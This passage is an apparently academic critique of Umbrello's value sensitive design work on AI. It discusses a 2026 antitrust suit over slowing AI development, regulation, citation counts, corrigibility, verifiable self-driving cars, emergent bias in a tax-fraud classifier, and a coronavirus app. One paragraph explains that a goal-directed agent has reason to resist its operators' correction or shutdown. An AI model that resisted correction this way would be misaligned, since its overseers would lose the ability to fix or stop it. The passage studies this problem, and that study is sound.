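On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development for the sake of safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. Within a week, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a lawsuit in California. They alleged that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

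That statement describes much the same predicament as the two-company example, but the lawsuit adds a legal difficulty to the commercial one. The plaintiffs accept that a company can legally slow down by itself, but argue that the law forbids rivals from agreeing to slow down together. If they are right, a company in the example could test alone, which leaves it with the worst payoff in the table, but the two companies could not make the agreement that would benefit both.

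These are only allegations, and public support for a proposal may fall well short of an agreement. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Agreeing on what a safety test should cover is different from agreeing to slow down, but a requirement for six months of testing would do both.

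### Shared requirements as a basis for law

The best reply to the incentive problem is that VSD can supply the content of a rule that someone else enforces. In the two-company example, a fine of more than 1 unit for early release would make testing the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. A regulator would have to define adequate testing, and a good starting point would be a requirement that companies, doctors and patients had already worked out together. Fortune reports that even the plaintiffs in the antitrust case do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

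Work on design and AI governance gives this reply some support. In another chapter of the handbook from the Delft Design for Values Institute, Kroes and van de Poel argue that nobody can measure moral values objectively, because deciding how to measure them involves value judgements. But they think technical codes and standards can help people reach a justified consensus. Chesterman (2023) finds an overlapping consensus on norms among published AI principles, and describes the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines as a precursor to the draft AI Act of 2021. Umbrello needs this kind of progression, though the order of events does not prove that agreement on values led to the law.

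This reply also fits Umbrello's decision to address his recommendations to committees like the one in the House of Lords, which can put proposals to a government. But the government must be willing to act, and when the AI leaders called for regulation in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea.

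## Its links to AI safety and the work that cites it

Umbrello wrote for a special issue on AI safety but drew mostly on design ethics. Of the 62 references in *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach*, 42 concern design ethics, including VSD and responsible innovation, and two concern AI safety. The other 18 include six parliamentary and government documents, along with works in sociology, economics and philosophy. A few references could go in a different group. For example, an article by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven on keeping meaningful human control over autonomous systems counts here as design ethics but could also count as AI safety.

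The two safety references are Baum's article, which supplied the phrase "beneficial AI", and a chapter that Umbrello wrote with Angelo De Bellis in 2018. Umbrello also had a connection to Baum, having been a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum co-founded. He mentions "abundant AI risk research" as a reason for urgency but cites none of it there.

Twenty-one of the paper's 62 references appear in a single sentence listing technologies to which people have applied value sensitive design, from wind turbines to seizure detectors. A referee objected to this sentence in the draft, saying Umbrello should explain what each work contributed instead of citing so many at once to fill out the list. Umbrello added some examples of the technologies and kept all 21 citations.

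A safety researcher could therefore learn from the paper how widely designers have used VSD, but not how it compares with other ideas for getting AI developers to cooperate. The paper does not cite *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model how competing teams may skimp on safety to finish first. This omission is surprising because Umbrello and De Bellis had cited that work a year earlier, and it addresses the problem that most worried the special issue's editors.

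### The 2018 chapter on intelligent agents

Umbrello and De Bellis's *A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents* (2018) appeared in Yampolskiy's edited volume *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*. They use "intelligent agent" to mean a system that takes in information about its surroundings, decides and acts, such as a self-driving car or a care robot. They argue that designers should build values into such agents early, but allow that another method may suit the task better than VSD.

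Umbrello and De Bellis compare VSD with two ways of assigning responsibility, taken from the ethicist Neelke Doorn. Under a merit-based approach, people receive praise or blame for the results of their work. The two authors worry that fear of blame would discourage creative risks, and that it is hard to know whom to blame when many professionals have contributed to a system. A rights-based approach protects potential victims through strict liability and informed consent. But users may not understand what they are consenting to, and developers might pay people to drop their objections.

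Umbrello and De Bellis think VSD avoids these problems because designers look for harms before they happen. The comparison is a little unfair because preventing harm and deciding who is responsible for it are different tasks, and a company that used VSD could still injure someone.

For a self-driving car, the conceptual investigation would include deciding how far the car should follow fixed rules, such as traffic laws, and how far it should adapt to the particular case. Designers might agree at the start that safety comes first, then find in road tests that a car is safer when it drives more like a person. The empirical investigation would examine how people treat an agent and whether the agent behaves consistently. The technical investigation would include deciding whether to put the agent in a robot, in ordinary software or in several household devices.

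A care robot illustrates how these investigations affect one another. Its designers may at first have it ask an elderly person's permission before every small task, then discover that the constant questions frustrate the person and interfere with the help. They would then need to study how the two interact and reconsider what the robot should do. Friedman's team made a similar discovery about cookie notices. Umbrello and De Bellis did not build or test an agent, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet adapted VSD for this purpose.

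### What the chapter took from research on value alignment

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Umbrello and De Bellis cite several works on this problem from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of alignment research, mostly to show that it is hard. They cite Nate Soares when they warn that a finite list of rules would produce tangled logic, and Jessica Taylor and colleagues when they warn about the effects of arranging an agent's goals in a top-down hierarchy. They do not explain the works' technical proposals or how a design team might use them.

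In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues ask how to build an agent that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. This is difficult because an agent with a goal usually has a reason to resist any change that would stop it from reaching that goal. Umbrello and De Bellis cite the work only in passing, once on the difficulty of calculating which action is moral and once for a general remark that intelligent technology should interact with its users in an expected and ethical way. Yet their own argument relies on designers being able to modify an agent if something goes wrong. A care robot in 2018 would not have resisted an update, but for the more advanced agents that alignment researchers have in mind, VSD's cycle of testing and redesign would depend on solving corrigibility.

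VSD could also help alignment researchers. Even if an agent always accepted correction, its operators would need to know what to correct, and anyone who wants a system to learn human values has to decide whose values to use. VSD offers ways to investigate both questions. This is probably the best argument for bringing the two fields together, but Umbrello and De Bellis do not develop it in any detail.

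In 2019, Umbrello identified a different gap. He wrote that the chapter had provided a basis for designing stakeholders' values into agents and a way to settle moral overload, but had not really explained how VSD could bring conflicting groups closer together. He therefore focused on the groups rather than the agents. His description is generous about moral overload, since the chapter recommends a method flexible enough to handle trade-offs, such as those between a care robot's capability and its safety, but gives no procedure for making them.

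### How often people cite the paper, and for what

In June 2026, the University of Turin's catalogue listed 38 Scopus citations and 31 Web of Science citations for *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach*. The two indexes overlap heavily, so adding the figures would count many citations twice. Crossref lists 191 citations for Umbrello and van de Poel's 2021 paper. Indexes count citations differently, but a gap this large suggests that the later paper has had more influence.

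The citation totals do not separate Umbrello's own citations from other people's, or passing mentions from real use. Meng-Leong How, who also wrote for the special issue in 2019, lists the paper among work on coordination. Umbrello cited it in two later papers for other purposes.

Umbrello and van de Poel cite the 2019 paper once, for the claim that user autonomy is a particularly important value in technology design. But autonomy is not among the twelve values Umbrello counted. Control and consent are the closest, and readers have to work out the connection themselves.

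Umbrello and Yampolskiy, in *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, make more use of the results. They write that the 2019 study showed people involved in British AI prized transparency, control, data privacy and security. That order matches the 2019 bar chart, not the table. This is weak evidence that the chart's higher figure for data privacy is correct, since Umbrello may have repeated what he wrote in 2019. They leave out Umbrello's caveat that the contributors did not represent everyone AI affects. They also cite the study when they list trust, autonomy, transparency and privacy as values that matter on the road, although trust and autonomy are not in the table.

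Umbrello and his co-author did not repeat the count in either paper or test whether a shared list of values had helped anyone coordinate. They cite the 2019 study to show that certain values matter to people, but they could have cited many other works for that.

Yampolskiy, the AI safety researcher among these co-authors, had also edited the 2018 volume and co-edited the special issue, so much of the connection between Umbrello's work and AI safety comes through him.

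### A self-driving car that engineers can check

If a self-driving car mounts the pavement and kills a pedestrian, and its engineers cannot reconstruct why, it is hard to hold anyone responsible. Umbrello and Yampolskiy therefore recommend a belief-desire-intention model for the software that decides when such a car should brake or swerve. The software represents the state of the road (beliefs), the car's goals (desires) and the actions under way (intentions) separately, so engineers can check the high-level decisions apart from the controls that carry them out. They can also use mathematical methods to verify that those decisions respect a value such as safety.

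This provides something like the ex ante transparency that Chris Reed described to the House of Lords committee. However, Umbrello and Yampolskiy admit that such a rigid structure rules out learning from experience, which is what makes machine learning attractive. They leave open whether VSD could balance people's values in a system that does learn.

They also argue that designers should treat transparency as a means to other values, such as safety and trust, not an end in itself. Publishing all of a car's source code, for example, could help people tamper with it. If this is right, transparency's first place in the 2019 count is less informative than it looks, because the count does not show which other values the contributors wanted it to serve.

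### When a system learns its way out of its values

Many AI systems have to learn, and Umbrello and van de Poel argue that learning can undo what the designers intended. They imagine a tax office that wants a neural network to pick out tax returns for extra scrutiny. The inputs might include the tax a person owes, the exemptions claimed, any earlier suspicion of fraud, and the person's age, sex and address. The output is yes or no. The office could train the network to imitate experienced civil servants, or to find cases similar to those where investigations had uncovered fraud.

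Freedom from bias is an important value here, and designers using traditional VSD might turn it into a requirement that the network not use ethnicity. They might also exclude postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnicity. They would need to check whether the training data were representative and whether the civil servants' own decisions were biased. Even then, the network might behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody had written. Umbrello and van de Poel call this bias emergent, because it comes from the way the system learned, and opaque, because people may not be able to find it by inspecting the network.

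Suppose, for example, that people in each of two occupations file 1,000 returns, 50 of them fraudulent, and the office happens to inspect 200 from the first and 100 from the second. It can expect to find about ten frauds in the first and five in the second. If the network learns from the number of frauds found and ignores the number of inspections, it will rate the first occupation as twice as suspicious. The office will then inspect more of those returns and find still more fraud. If most people in that occupation belong to one ethnic group, the office will discriminate against that group, even though the network uses neither ethnicity nor postcodes.

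Umbrello and van de Poel say that a system may "disembody" a value in this way, losing what its designers had built in. As a partial remedy, they suggest training the network for fairness as well as fraud detection. Alignment researchers have a similar concern, that a trained system may not pursue what its designers intended, but Umbrello and van de Poel cite none of the alignment papers from the 2018 chapter.

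### Three changes to the method

To deal with learning systems, Umbrello and van de Poel first add norms to the middle level of the values hierarchy, taken from seven principles for socially beneficial AI by Luciano Floridi and colleagues. Under the principle of situational fairness, for instance, designers must remove irrelevant variables and their proxies from the data, which would cover the tax office's postcodes. To catch bias that emerges later, the office would need the principle of falsifiability and incremental deployment. Under this principle, designers must set requirements that a test could show the system fails to meet, and release the system in small steps.

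Another change is to distinguish the values a design should promote from those it should respect. Umbrello and van de Poel take the values to promote, such as good health, from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The values to respect are human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which come from the European Union's expert group on AI. Designers should promote the UN's goals as far as possible but treat the EU group's values as constraints that any acceptable design must meet.

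This distinction could make moral overload less common. If a design must meet minimums only for the values to be respected, more options will usually pass, and designers can choose the one that does most for the values they want to promote. But the minimums can still conflict. For example, the tax office may need to record people's ethnicity to check whether its network is fair, while some taxpayers regard the recording itself as a harm.

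Finally, Umbrello and van de Poel extend VSD to the whole life of a system. Designers analyse the context, identify values, formulate requirements and build prototypes, then repeat the process if the system develops unexpectedly. For as long as the tax office used its network, it would have to keep checking which returns the network selected.

In 2019, Umbrello took most of his list of values from evidence that stakeholders contributed. In his later work with van de Poel, the two start with values from the UN and the EU's expert group, then look to stakeholders for values specific to the context and for help interpreting the others. Governments have already endorsed the UN's goals, which may make agreement easier, but the groups who are supposed to coordinate have less say over which values count.

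### A coronavirus app and the case for trials

Umbrello and van de Poel apply their method to Corona Datenspende, an app from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's disease control agency. In April 2020 the institute asked people with smartphones and smartwatches to share data such as their heart rate, sleep and postcode, so that researchers could map the spread of infection. Umbrello and van de Poel start from the prevention of harm, derive norms on privacy and fairness from it, and then translate those norms into technical requirements. They point out that even data grouped by postcode could lead to discrimination against people in particular areas.

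They call this a contact tracing app, but they describe it as mapping likely infections, not recording who had met whom. Some of the risks they discuss, such as people turning off their phones to hide their contacts, fit other apps better. The app was already in use, so they could only show how designers might have applied the method. Like Umbrello in his reading of the House of Lords evidence, they did not interview users themselves, and drew instead on public statements and an open letter to the Dutch government from sixty scientists and experts.

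The letter warned that an app could give people a false sense of security. They might then keep less distance from others, and infections could rise. Umbrello and van de Poel think designers can hardly predict such effects without trying an app out. They recommend starting with very small tests of a mock-up and then running larger trials, much as medical researchers do with new drugs.

Trials can also reveal differences between what people ask for and what they do. Umbrello and De Bellis had noted that some users who want control over cookies skip the prompt that offers it. A committee that invited written evidence about a health app might find that doctors, patients and software companies all valued safety. But to find out whether the app made anyone safer, the committee would need to have people use it and record what happened.
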